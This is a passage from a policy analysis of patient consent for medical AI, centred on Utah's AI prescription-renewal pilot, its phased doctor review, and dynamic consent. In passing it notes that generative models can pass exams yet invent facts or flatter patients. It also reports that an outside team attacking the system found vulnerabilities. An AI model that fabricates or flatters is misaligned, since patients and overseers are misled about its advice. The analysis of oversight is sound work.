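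The commentary's other objections are more serious. Whether a tool counts as low-risk depends heavily on clinicians catching its errors, but Mello and colleagues acknowledge that workload, automation bias and unfamiliarity with a tool's weaknesses can undermine that check. Hospitals may also be unable to estimate the risk. The commentary cites a 2025 CHIME Foundation survey in which only 8% of health care organisations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that cannot assess a tool will be tempted to put it in the "neither" category, because that requires no further work. Requiring the hospital to record its reasons, and to revisit them after errors, would help somewhat.

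The Stanford Law School commentary concludes that health care should learn from online privacy, where people agree to policies they cannot realistically read, understand, evaluate or negotiate. It recommends that a competent intermediary evaluate AI for patients, though by its own account none exists yet in health care. The evidence for the comparison concerns data, and according to the commentary, almost nobody has measured whether patients understand disclosures about medical AI or how often they opt out when they can.

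Disclosure also doesn't excuse a program that works badly or unfairly, even if patients understand perfectly what they are told. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, urge bioethicists to separate autonomy from beneficence (whether a practice helps patients) and justice (whether it treats them fairly). If the sepsis program works badly for patients like Mr. Park, the hospital has to fix it or stop using it, no matter what the hospital told him.

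### What a clinician can do when a patient refuses

Once patients know about AI, some will ask their doctors not to use it. Rodriguez's rule would not require the doctor to agree. Temsah and colleagues think the doctor should often agree anyway, and they describe limits on doing so.

Their answer builds on their distinction between negative and positive claims. A patient makes a negative claim when she wants AI kept out of her care, such as by objecting to her doctor entering her notes into a language model run by an outside company. She makes a positive claim, which they consider weaker, when she wants the hospital to supply a separate human service, such as a clinician doing by hand what the software does for everyone else.

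Temsah and colleagues compare refusing a language model to refusing trainee participation or overlapping surgery, in which one surgeon runs two operations whose times overlap. They think a blood test is a weaker comparison because it is a separate procedure, while the model may be summarising records, searching the literature and suggesting treatments all at once. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing about trainee participation and overlapping surgery. But while they have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and their health information, they don't clearly have the same claim over what their doctors consult while thinking.

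Suppose Ruth tells her doctor not to use a language model in treating her depression. Temsah and colleagues recommend six steps:

1. The doctor asks what Ruth means by this and what worries her. She may object to her notes leaving the clinic, or to software suggesting a drug.
2. The doctor tells her where a model materially contributes to her care, and whether anyone outside the clinic processes information that identifies her.
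3. The doctor works out which uses the clinic can avoid safely and without an excessive demand on its resources.
4. The doctor explains the alternatives and their drawbacks, such as a slower review of her records, and says so if there is no equivalent service without the model.
5. The doctor records the conversation, Ruth's reasons, what they agreed to leave out and any limits.
6. The doctor respects her preference where feasible, without assuming that she has a right to a complete parallel service.

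By the end, the doctor might agree to choose Ruth's antidepressant without consulting the model but be unable to remove it from the clinic's record search. Ruth would then have more than disclosure but less than a veto. The first step may be the most useful, because "no AI" can mean many things. Ruth's instruction would be much easier to follow if someone had asked her whether software could still read the sertraline entry on her medication list.

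Temsah and colleagues say that refusal must not lead to coercion or to a reduction in otherwise appropriate care, yet they list slower review among the consequences of refusing. These are compatible if the clinic withholds only what the model would have contributed, but not if it moves Ruth to the back of the queue. The harder problem is that a clinic can make almost any use of a model unavoidable by building it into the record system. Temsah and colleagues want institutions to define in advance when using a model is the default, optional or forbidden, which would at least force a clinic to consider refusals before it buys the system.

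### Drawing the line at human oversight

A small British survey suggests that telling patients might not be enough in one situation. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) asked 42 people in May and June 2024 what ethical guidance for health professionals who use AI should contain. The respondents included 19 patients and 13 health professionals.

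Some respondents thought that a professional who uses AI merely as a tool does not need the patient's express consent. They thought consent was necessary only if AI recommendations were carried out without human oversight, which this report calls autonomous AI action. Some of these respondents may well have been health professionals, but Smith and Ives do not say which group they came from. Others wanted consent for AI advice too, partly because it would give patients a chance to ask questions.

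Most respondents wanted patients to have a choice about AI as well as being told about it. Of the 42, 32 rated it important or essential that patients know when clinicians use AI, 26 that clinicians get informed consent before using it, and 27 that patients with capacity be able to reject it. The difference of five or six people means very little, because the survey was a pilot that recruited partly through social media.

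One respondent asked what happens to a patient who says no: "No treatment?" Another thought that a right to refuse is a real right only if an equally available alternative exists. Supporters of disclosure without a veto can also use this point, because telling patients they have no choice may be more honest than asking for consent they cannot withhold.

### When no clinician makes the decision

Most of these proposals assume that a clinician is supervising the AI. Mello and colleagues leave out autonomous AI because its use in health care "is rare", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), a summary of the JAMA paper of the same name. This omission was reasonable in 2025 but is becoming less so. Temsah and colleagues go further and say that language models should not make final diagnostic or treatment decisions autonomously.

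The comparison with other tools largely fails once AI acts alone. The patient who had no interest in the plumber's tools went on to say, "I trust the physician." That trust extends to any tool the physician chooses, but when software renews a prescription by itself, no physician is using it for that patient. Mello's slides list a similar argument against disclosure, that patients care about their physicians' judgments and not how physicians reach them. That argument is weak when the physician makes no judgment.

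However, acting without approval is a reason to ask the patient only if the tool can also do harm. Laboratories already release some routine results automatically if they pass preset checks, and few patients would expect a say in that. Appointment reminders also go out without anyone approving them. The framework from Mello and colleagues can partly account for the combination of acting alone and being able to do harm. Without a clinician to intercept mistakes, more of them will reach patients, so the estimated risk rises and more tools should require notice or consent.

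The framework has a gap, however, because a clinic can owe a patient less by giving her fewer options. If the clinic offers a human alternative, she can opt out, and a risky system requires her consent. If the clinic abolishes the alternative, she may no longer have a meaningful way to act on the information, and the same system requires only notice. To avoid this, the clinic would have to consider whether it could reasonably offer a choice, not only whether it currently does.

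Stein and colleagues deal with autonomy more directly. They propose three levels of communication: written disclosure for low-risk systems, assent for intermediate ones and full informed consent for high-risk ones. Assent means telling the patient about the system and getting her agreement without a full discussion of risks and alternatives. They place truly autonomous systems at the consent level, along with systems whose users are very likely to defer to them, because a clinician who approves everything provides little oversight. The advisory council members disliked the idea of AI having sole responsibility for treatment decisions, rating it 1.38 out of 5 on average.

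Stein and colleagues' framework still leaves some cases unclear, because they also say that a highly reliable system may need only assent even where the clinical risk is elevated. A system that renews blood pressure tablets on its own and almost never makes a mistake would need consent because it is autonomous, but perhaps only assent because it is reliable. For Ruth's renewals, assent seems enough. The case for full consent is much stronger for a change of dose, because it affects her body in a new way and she has fainted after one before.

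Rodriguez's rule applies easily to autonomous action, since a system that makes a decision is a meaningful participant in it. But the timing of disclosure matters more when AI acts on its own than when it assists. If AI helps to read a scan, the patient can hear about it with the result and still decide what treatment to accept. If AI changes her dose and she learns of it only afterwards, she may already have taken the tablet. She has to be told early enough to decline, and she needs another way to get her medicine if she does.

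The review *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* considers conventional consent forms insufficient for autonomous systems. It recommends telling patients when they are dealing with an AI agent, giving them plain-language summaries of the risks and alternatives, and having clinicians relate the AI's recommendations to each patient's values. These measures are sensible, but they mostly inform the patient and don't settle what happens if she refuses.

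The worry about overloading patients still applies, and may grow, because an agent can act far more often than a doctor. If an agent adjusts a heart failure patient's diuretic every few days, asking her before each change would defeat much of its purpose, but asking her once before it starts would take a few minutes.

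## The case for leaving limits to regulators and institutions

A patient deciding whether to let software renew her prescriptions can learn very little from her own experience about how often it makes serious mistakes. If one renewal in 200 contains a serious error, a patient who renews a prescription four times a year for ten years has about an 82% chance of never encountering one. If she never does, she will probably conclude that the system is safe. At that rate, a regulator that has doctors check 1,250 renewals will almost certainly find at least one serious error, provided the doctors recognise it.

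On this view, regulators and institutions should use pooled evidence to decide once, for everyone, how far AI may act. Medicine already treats drugs and devices this way. Nobody expects a patient to work out whether a blood thinner causes too many bleeds. Asking her to set the limits on AI would give a technical job to someone poorly equipped to do it, and her signed consent might make an unsafe system look acceptable.

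A regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale, but any patient can still decline to take it. The comparison with drugs is therefore a good argument for letting regulators forbid or restrict AI actions, but a much weaker one for stopping patients from adding their own limits.

### What Utah agreed to

Utah's prescription pilot shows how such a decision gets made. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive a rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a twelve-month contract with Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. The signed contract is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah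 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Under the contract, the licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting its software authorise renewals. Nor will it act against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber when that doctor relies on the software and has no direct contact with the patient. Once prior review ends, the named prescriber may therefore be a doctor who has approved a general protocol but never seen the case. The waiver does not affect patients' right to sue.

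The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a dose. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

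To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in her health and whether the drug is working. If her answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they don't, or if they conflict, it sends the case to a doctor.

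### How much a doctor checks

The contract reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month.

Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the 250 in the signed contract refers to patients, whatever drugs they take. Spread over 192 drugs, that is little more than one patient per drug, so prior review could have ended before any doctor had checked how the software handled a particular blood thinner.

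Utah has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The January report was wrong about the contract as signed, but it is close to the current rule.

Pharmacists can also send any AI renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and Doctronic must label these renewals so that pharmacists recognise them. This power will matter more in the later phases, when the pharmacist may be the only professional to see a renewal before the patient takes the tablets.

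In early November 2026, a clinician still had to authorise every request. The original term had ended in October, and any continuation required a new decision by the office. Up to that point, the system had made recommendations that clinicians approved or rejected, although news reports often call it autonomous, so there was not yet any evidence from Utah about autonomous AI action.

### How good is the evidence?

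The main evidence before the launch was a study by Doctronic's own scientists of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. A state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026).

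That is a reasonable result for AI advice about a new complaint, but for a renewal, the software has to detect when a drug that suited the patient last year no longer does. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

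About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its software and the doctors disagreed. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

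Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 31% of the software's escalations for clinical reasons overly cautious.

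The 97% figure is flattering, because the second review could only raise it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on information that the chatbot had gathered. If it failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the doctor might have had no reason to suspect an ulcer either. The state's slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, make a fairer comparison: the doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. Even so, the American College of Physicians is right that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to use independently. (How reliably reviewers catch errors is a further question.)

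The state has also set different requirements for different companies. Doctronic's signed contract lists measures, such as agreement with doctors, but sets no minimum score. Legion Health, which later received permission to renew some psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to a briefing by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would fall below both thresholds if the two companies measure agreement in the same way.

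Even a perfect score over 250 cases would not rule out rare but serious harm. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, the first 250 would have a 78% chance of including no such case. This is a reason to keep reviewing after the first phase, but patients in the second phase would bear the risk while the state collected the evidence.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

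The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review is a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger that April, but not to the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a doctor. The pilot is heading toward such renewals.

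The state did tighten the rules, however. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It has since removed both flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital. The office also proposed that the software ask patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel about signs of bleeding before each renewal, and that these patients see a doctor at around day 90. It proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The proposals did not mention hydrochlorothiazide, the related diuretic that Ruth takes.

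These changes are probably the best argument for leaving limits to institutions. A patient who knows enough to worry can refuse to let AI renew her flecainide, but that protects only her. The state could take the drug off the list for everyone. It could also object to Doctronic's terms of service, which few patients would have read and none could have negotiated. Those terms disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

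The office was less strict about medical records. It considered allowing renewals only if Doctronic could obtain the patient's full record or the patient agreed to a free video visit. It conceded that a full record matters most in long-term illness. But by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut out the people the pilot could help most. Utah also already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take the video visit, and ask those who decline why.

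This lets patients decide whether to share data that affects the safety of an action. Someone who withholds her record for privacy may not realise that she is also withholding the blood test result that would have stopped the renewal. If the state keeps this choice, Doctronic should explain that consequence when it asks.

### What a patient in Utah can control

Nobody in Utah has to use Doctronic. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI policy office, described the state's role as ensuring safety and transparency so that patients can decide for themselves, according to a commentary in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). Before the software discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient:

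- who the company is and how to contact it;
- that she is dealing with generative AI;
- exactly how it will use and share her data;
- how to complain to the state.

The patient has to acknowledge this and consent to take part in the programme. The required disclosures contain a good deal about data but very little about the renewal itself. They omit how often the software makes mistakes and whether a doctor will check her renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

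Under the agreement, a participant can also require a doctor's review of a single renewal by requesting it "at any point in the renewal process", and Doctronic must present this option clearly throughout. According to the state's published answers, she need not give a reason. If she asks before the software sends the renewal, a doctor reviews it first. This will be a real control once the software starts to act alone, and it takes little effort to use.

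But the doctor will be one of Doctronic's and not her own, so she may not get the conversation about her values that Ploug and Holm have in mind. The contract also has no provision for a standing preference, so she has to remember to ask each time. And the state exempted the software from telehealth providers' usual duty to make a medical record available to the patient, which would make it harder for her to contest a renewal afterwards.

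If Ruth lived in Utah, she would get some of what she wants. Both of her drugs are on the list. During the first phase, a doctor would check every renewal of her blood pressure tablets, and she would have no choice about this. The ban on dose changes is stricter than she asked for. She could keep AI from renewing her antidepressant by not asking it to, but the software would still take that drug into account when it checked her blood pressure tablets for interactions.

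Utah's patients can therefore add human review but cannot waive it. That seems right while there is so little evidence, because a patient who waived review would be relying on an error rate that nobody yet knows.

### Whether a state office should decide

Some critics accept that an institution should set the limits but think Utah has chosen the wrong institution. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen made the legal case for this view in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, they see possible benefits in carefully defined settings, especially if patients take their medicines more regularly, but worry about drugs that need frequent dose adjustments and patients whose health can change quickly.

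They also ask whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, should have reviewed the software before anyone used it. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the pilot suspended, quotes their view that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device" and their warning that nothing will happen unless the FDA acts. Doctronic considers its software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA said in July 2026 that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and it has not intervened.

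Michelle Mello, whose framework for telling patients about AI left out autonomous systems, took up the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes her as saying that it deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", given how hard it can be to see a doctor in rural areas. She praised the phased review but criticised the thin evidence before launch and the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. (The state has since started one, and it lists Mello among its advisers.)

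Mello also identified a drawback that no agreement rate would measure, which is that patients may miss useful visits to the doctor. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check other things during the visit. The software might correctly renew a patient's blood pressure tablets, but the patient could then miss a visit where the doctor would have noticed a suspicious mole. Utah reduces this problem by requiring patients to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, but how much depends on the number allowed.

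Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that a generative model that interprets tests, chooses doses and counsels patients should be licensed like a practitioner rather than regulated as a device, because its role is closer to a practitioner's. He thinks the FDA's approach to devices suits tools with one narrow use, such as reading CT scans. Under his proposal, a model would have to demonstrate defined competencies before it practised, and a central body would keep monitoring it afterwards. Board-style exams would not be enough, because a model can pass them and still invent facts, flatter the patient or behave unpredictably with real cases.

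Utah is considering something similar. Its slides for the medical board list four possible long-term models:

- AI works under a doctor's collaboration and oversight, as some non-physician clinicians do.
- AI earns a licence, with the FDA evaluating its training and the state supervising a "digital residency".
- Developers gather evidence in structured, monitored trials.
- Regulators oversee a system throughout its life, watching for bias, harm and declining performance.

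A digital residency is appealing because it would let a system gain autonomy gradually, as a junior doctor does. Unlike a junior doctor, however, the system could change overnight if its developer replaced the underlying model, so a licence would have to specify which changes require a new assessment. Neither Bressman's proposal nor Utah's list is developed enough to settle which changes those should be.

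### Late, captured or simply average

People who want stronger rights for patients can reply that regulators are often late. Utah's medical board heard about the pilot after launch, the independent evaluation also began after launch, and flecainide was on the approved list for months. Meanwhile, the programme is growing. On 5 October 2026 the state approved AI from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). About 40 more proposals were awaiting evaluation when the state briefed the medical board. Mello had warned of this scope creep, in which approval for one modest use quickly leads to many more.

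Regulators may also come to share the interests of the companies they regulate. Bressman describes a pattern in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and collect the evidence later. Utah's office answers that it and the licensing agency must approve every benchmark. But the law requires the office to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) reads much more like a promotion than a safety notice. This does not show that the office was lenient with Doctronic, and the office did act on several of its critics' complaints.

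Doctors are not neutral either. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing laws, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' fears for their income. A medical board made up of clinicians has expertise that a technology office lacks, but its members also have an interest in keeping clinicians in charge of renewals. A patient who leaves the decision to either body is trusting it to put her interests above its own.

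Ploug and Holm's objection that risk rules neglect individual patients' preferences would apply even to an honest and punctual regulator. In Utah, patients may differ on how readily the software should escalate a case to a doctor. After doctors found many escalations overly cautious, Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. For a patient who works shifts and often runs out of tablets, an unnecessary referral may mean several days without treatment, while Ruth might gladly have three unnecessary conversations with a doctor if the fourth caught a problem.

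A regulator can address much of this by limiting what the software may do and letting patients ask it to do less. Utah already does this by letting patients call in a doctor. It could easily go further by having Doctronic remember a patient's choice, so that someone who always wants a doctor to check her blood thinner would only have to say so once.

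## The case for consent that patients can change over time

Ruth's clinic could record once that a doctor must approve every change to her dose, so she wouldn't have to ask each time. But after a few more uneventful years she might find the check a nuisance, or after another faint she might want a doctor to approve her renewals as well. People who hold the fourth position would let her give permission task by task and change it whenever she likes. They can draw on more than a decade of experience with dynamic consent, though nearly all of it concerns research samples and data, not treatment.

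### Consent to uses nobody could describe

Dynamic consent comes from biobanks, which may keep a blood sample for decades. When the donor signs the consent form, nobody knows which studies will use the sample. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes problems with the usual approaches. Going back to every donor for each new study is expensive, and researchers lose many donors because they can't find them. Broad consent avoids this, but the donor then agrees to rules for sharing rather than to specific studies. Withdrawal is also often all or nothing, so a donor who objects to one project must either accept it or leave the biobank.

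Kaye and colleagues proposed an online consent system that biobank donors can keep using after they sign up. Donors can agree to everything, ask the biobank to approach them case by case, or set different rules for different kinds of research. The team developed the idea mainly for biobanks but thought it could also change how people take part in clinical care.

AI has since made the original problem worse. According to *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, evolving models may use patients' data in ways the patients could not have anticipated when they agreed. In *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026) object to companies training models on therapy transcripts under obscure terms of service, and want a separate, explicit opt-in. An analysis in *Nature Medicine* goes further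 and treats data rights as a fourth pillar of medical consent. According to GMJ News' summary of the analysis, *Data Rights Emerge as Fourth Pillar of Medical Consent* (2026), most healthcare institutions have not yet built explicit data governance into their consent processes.

These arguments about data also matter for AI that acts. An agent that adjusts a dose records how the patient responded, and its developer may well want to train on that record. Ruth might let software renew her tablets but refuse to let the company learn from the results, so her clinic should ask for her consent to each separately.

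### How a system works

The details vary, but a dynamic consent system generally works like this:

1. **Identity.** The participant logs in to a personal page, so that nobody else can change her choices.
2. **Notice.** The system tells her about a new study or a new use of her data, by letter, email or text message, as often as she has asked to hear.
3. **Choice.** She agrees, refuses or says she is unsure. She can also give a general answer that covers later requests of the same kind.
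4. **Record.** The system stores her answer. In the design from Kaye and colleagues, the answer travels with her data in a form that computers can read, so that outside researchers know what she allowed.
5. **Change or withdrawal.** She can revise one answer and leave the others alone, or leave the study altogether.
6. **Report back.** She hears who used her data or what they found, which may give her a reason to change an answer.

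CHRIS (Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol), a long-term health study in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011, but its form requires participants to say yes to some questions, such as whether staff may take blood. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) report in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* that if someone says no, an assistant explains why the study needs a yes. Anyone who still says no cannot take part.

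A clinic could handle the renewal of Ruth's blood pressure tablets in the same way. The software cannot safely renew her diuretic without reading her whole medication list, so the clinic would use the software only if Ruth let it read the list. If she refused after someone had explained this, her doctor would renew the tablets instead.

### What people did with it

Three projects have published figures on how often people changed their minds.

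| | CHRIS | CTRL pilot | Mackenzie's Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country** | Italy | Australia | Australia |
| **Purpose** | Long-term study of health and genetics | Genetic study of heart conditions | Genetic screening of couples |
| **People using the system** | 13,393 | 91 | 18,212 |
| **People who changed a choice** | 22 | 0 | 282 |

In CHRIS, more than 98% of participants agreed to each kind of data sharing. The 22 people who changed an answer between 2011 and 2018 did so after a median of 18 days, although one waited more than five years. They most often changed their answer about whether researchers should contact them about findings relevant to their health.

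Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023, *Evaluation of CTRL*) offered CTRL, an Australian web application, to people who had already joined a study of inherited heart conditions. Only about 15% of the study's 600 participants registered, and none came back to change a choice. The researchers ask how much anyone should invest in platforms that people barely use.

The largest test is Mackenzie's Mission, which told couples their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition and used a portal built from CTRL. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, report that 23.5% of participants answered at least one of ten optional questions about future research. The rest gave broad consent on another page. Among portal users who answered none of the questions, 91% had never opened the page containing them, so the low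 response rate is weak evidence that people prefer broad consent. Another 86 people, most of whom had had technical trouble with the portal, got a version that asked the same questions during enrolment, and 87% of them answered. That group is small and unusual, but the difference is too large to ignore.

The 282 people who changed their answers made 1,785 changes between them. More than half went from "unsure" to "yes", and only 249 were reversals between "yes" and "no". Most came within an hour of the first answer, presumably while people were still working through the page.

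Some of the later changes had an obvious prompt. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes. Another 43 people made 219 changes after an email warned them that the portal would close. News of a large data breach at a telecommunications company had no visible effect. People may rethink consent when something happens to them personally, but the portal listed the consent questions just below the test results, so some may simply have noticed the questions while looking for something else. Either way, a clinic that lets patients change their permissions cannot expect them to remember to log in and review those permissions.

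People seem to value being able to change their consent more than they use the option. CHRIS participants said in a 2014 survey that they valued it, and *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse* (Muller, van Thiel and colleagues, 2023) found similar support among Dutch patient panel members asked about a hypothetical case. The option may still make people more willing to consent, just as people may be more willing to sign an insurance policy if they can cancel it in the first fortnight, even though few do.

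It is not known whether dynamic consent keeps people in a study. Mascalzoni and colleagues believe it helped CHRIS keep participants, because someone who no longer wants to share data with outsiders can stop sharing it without leaving the study. This is plausible, but they did not formally measure the effect, and CHRIS has no comparison group with ordinary consent. The CTRL pilot found no difference between users and non-users in trust, satisfaction, regret or knowledge, but it had too few participants to provide strong evidence either way.

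None of these systems covered AI actions, and there appear to be no published tests with patients of one that does. The case for extending dynamic consent to AI actions therefore rests on argument and whatever evidence carries over from its use with research data.

### Why a patient's permission might need to change

The best reason to let patients change their consent is that their health changes. Ruth agreed to unchecked renewals because her blood pressure had been steady for years. If her kidneys start to fail, renewing her diuretic is no longer routine, and her earlier permission no longer fits. She may be the last to know, so it would be safer if the permission were written from the start to lapse when a test result moves outside a range her doctor has set. The doctor could then discuss with her what should replace it.

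Defenders can also argue that patients develop trust in a system by using it. Ruth might start by requiring prior review of every action, then relax that requirement as she sees the software get things right. People come to trust a new doctor in the same way, and this seems much better than asking her to decide everything on the first day.

But she can learn little about safety from her own experience, because a patient can go for years without meeting a rare but serious error. She can learn other things, such as whether the messages make sense, whether anyone answers when she asks for a doctor, and whether she misses the conversation. She has good reason to change her preferences based on what she learns, provided that someone else is measuring the error rate.

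### When a model update calls for fresh consent

The software will change too. Kondrup (2025), in *AI in Medicine*, suggests matching informed consent to each phase of an AI system's lifecycle. That makes sense for large steps, such as the move from training a system on patients' records to using it in their care. It helps less once the system is in use, because its developer may update it every few weeks, and a patient who hears that version 4.2 has replaced version 4.1 cannot tell whether the change is an improvement.

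A more workable test is whether the update changes what the patient agreed to. On this test, the clinic should ask Ruth again if:

- the software takes on a new task, such as changing a dose when she agreed only to renewals;
- a clinician will stop checking its actions beforehand;
- evidence shows that it has become riskier for patients like her, and the clinic still wants to use it;
- her data will go to a new recipient or serve a new purpose.

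Utah's planned move from review before renewal to review afterward would count, and a patient who joined while doctors approved every renewal should be told about it before her next renewal. A security patch, a clearer screen or the addition of a drug she does not take would not count.

Replacing the underlying model is a harder case, because the task stays the same but nobody yet knows the new model's error rate. Asking Ruth would not reveal it. It would be better to put every patient back on prior review until the clinic or a regulator has tested the new model. This would be expensive if the developer replaced the model every month, but it would also give the developer a reason to test replacements properly before releasing them.

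Small updates can also add up. If the clinic compares each version only with the previous one, it may never find a material change, even though the software now behaves quite differently from the version Ruth accepted. Someone other than the developer should compare each new version with the one in use when she last gave permission, because the developer has an interest in calling its own changes minor.

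CHRIS has gone through something similar with data. In 2018 it began studies that invite people back because of their genes, which required a new policy on telling participants about their results. The researchers asked participants for their views, rewrote the consent question to offer choices about four types of result, and introduced it in the next round of visits. It was reasonable for a research study to wait until the next visit, but a clinic would have to ask patients before its software started changing doses.

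### Actions that cannot wait for an answer

If a biobank gets no reply, it can leave the sample in the freezer. In Mackenzie's Mission, the portal recorded "unsure" for people who opened the page and left without answering, and nobody was harmed.

Suppose instead that an agent looks after a man with heart failure, who gains two kilograms of fluid over a weekend. It asks his permission to increase his diuretic dose. If he doesn't see the message until Monday, he may need to be admitted to hospital by then. If the agent goes ahead without an answer, it ignores the control he asked for, and it may also be wrong about the dose. He therefore has to decide in advance what the agent should do if he doesn't answer. It should probably pass the question to a clinician on duty within a few hours, which requires the clinic to have one.

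A patient who withdraws permission cannot undo a dose she has already taken. Withdrawing data can also come too late, and *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* recommends warning participants that training a model on their data is practically irreversible. The bigger difference between withdrawing from treatment and withdrawing data is what the patient needs next. A donor who leaves a biobank leaves no gap in her own care, but if the man with heart failure dismisses his agent, someone still has to adjust his diuretic, perhaps that day, and someone should review the changes the agent has already made. A "withdraw" button is therefore safe only if it hands the work to a clinician who has time to do it.

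### Consent fatigue

Haas and colleagues saw no sign of consent fatigue in the CTRL pilot. They define it as the burden of continual contact and continual requests for decisions, and critics of dynamic consent have long worried about it. Over 90% of registered users worked through all the questions, and nobody asked for less contact.

The pilot was a very mild test of fatigue. The researchers emailed 50 people that a new project was using their data, and five of them received a second email. An agent that asked about a diuretic twice a week would send more than a hundred requests a year. Fatigue is also hard to detect, because a person who has stopped reading the emails behaves the same as one who is happy with them. If a patient taps "approve" without reading, the clinic records consent that the patient has barely given.

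Kaye and colleagues reply that dynamic consent does not force anyone to keep deciding. A participant can give broad consent, turn off updates, or take a break, perhaps because a chronic condition has got worse. This is sensible for a biobank, but AI software is likely to act most when a patient's condition worsens, which is also when her old permissions are most likely to be out of date. A patient who wants a break at that point should be able to pass the decisions to her doctor or a relative, so that the old permissions do not stay in force.

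Defenders can also cut the number of requests with good defaults. Mackenzie's Mission suggests that most people will keep the default, so the choice of default matters more than the number of options on the page. Broad consent may be a fair default for a research study, but prior review seems better for actions that could do serious harm. Although prior review takes up clinicians' time, it gives more protection to patients who never open the page.

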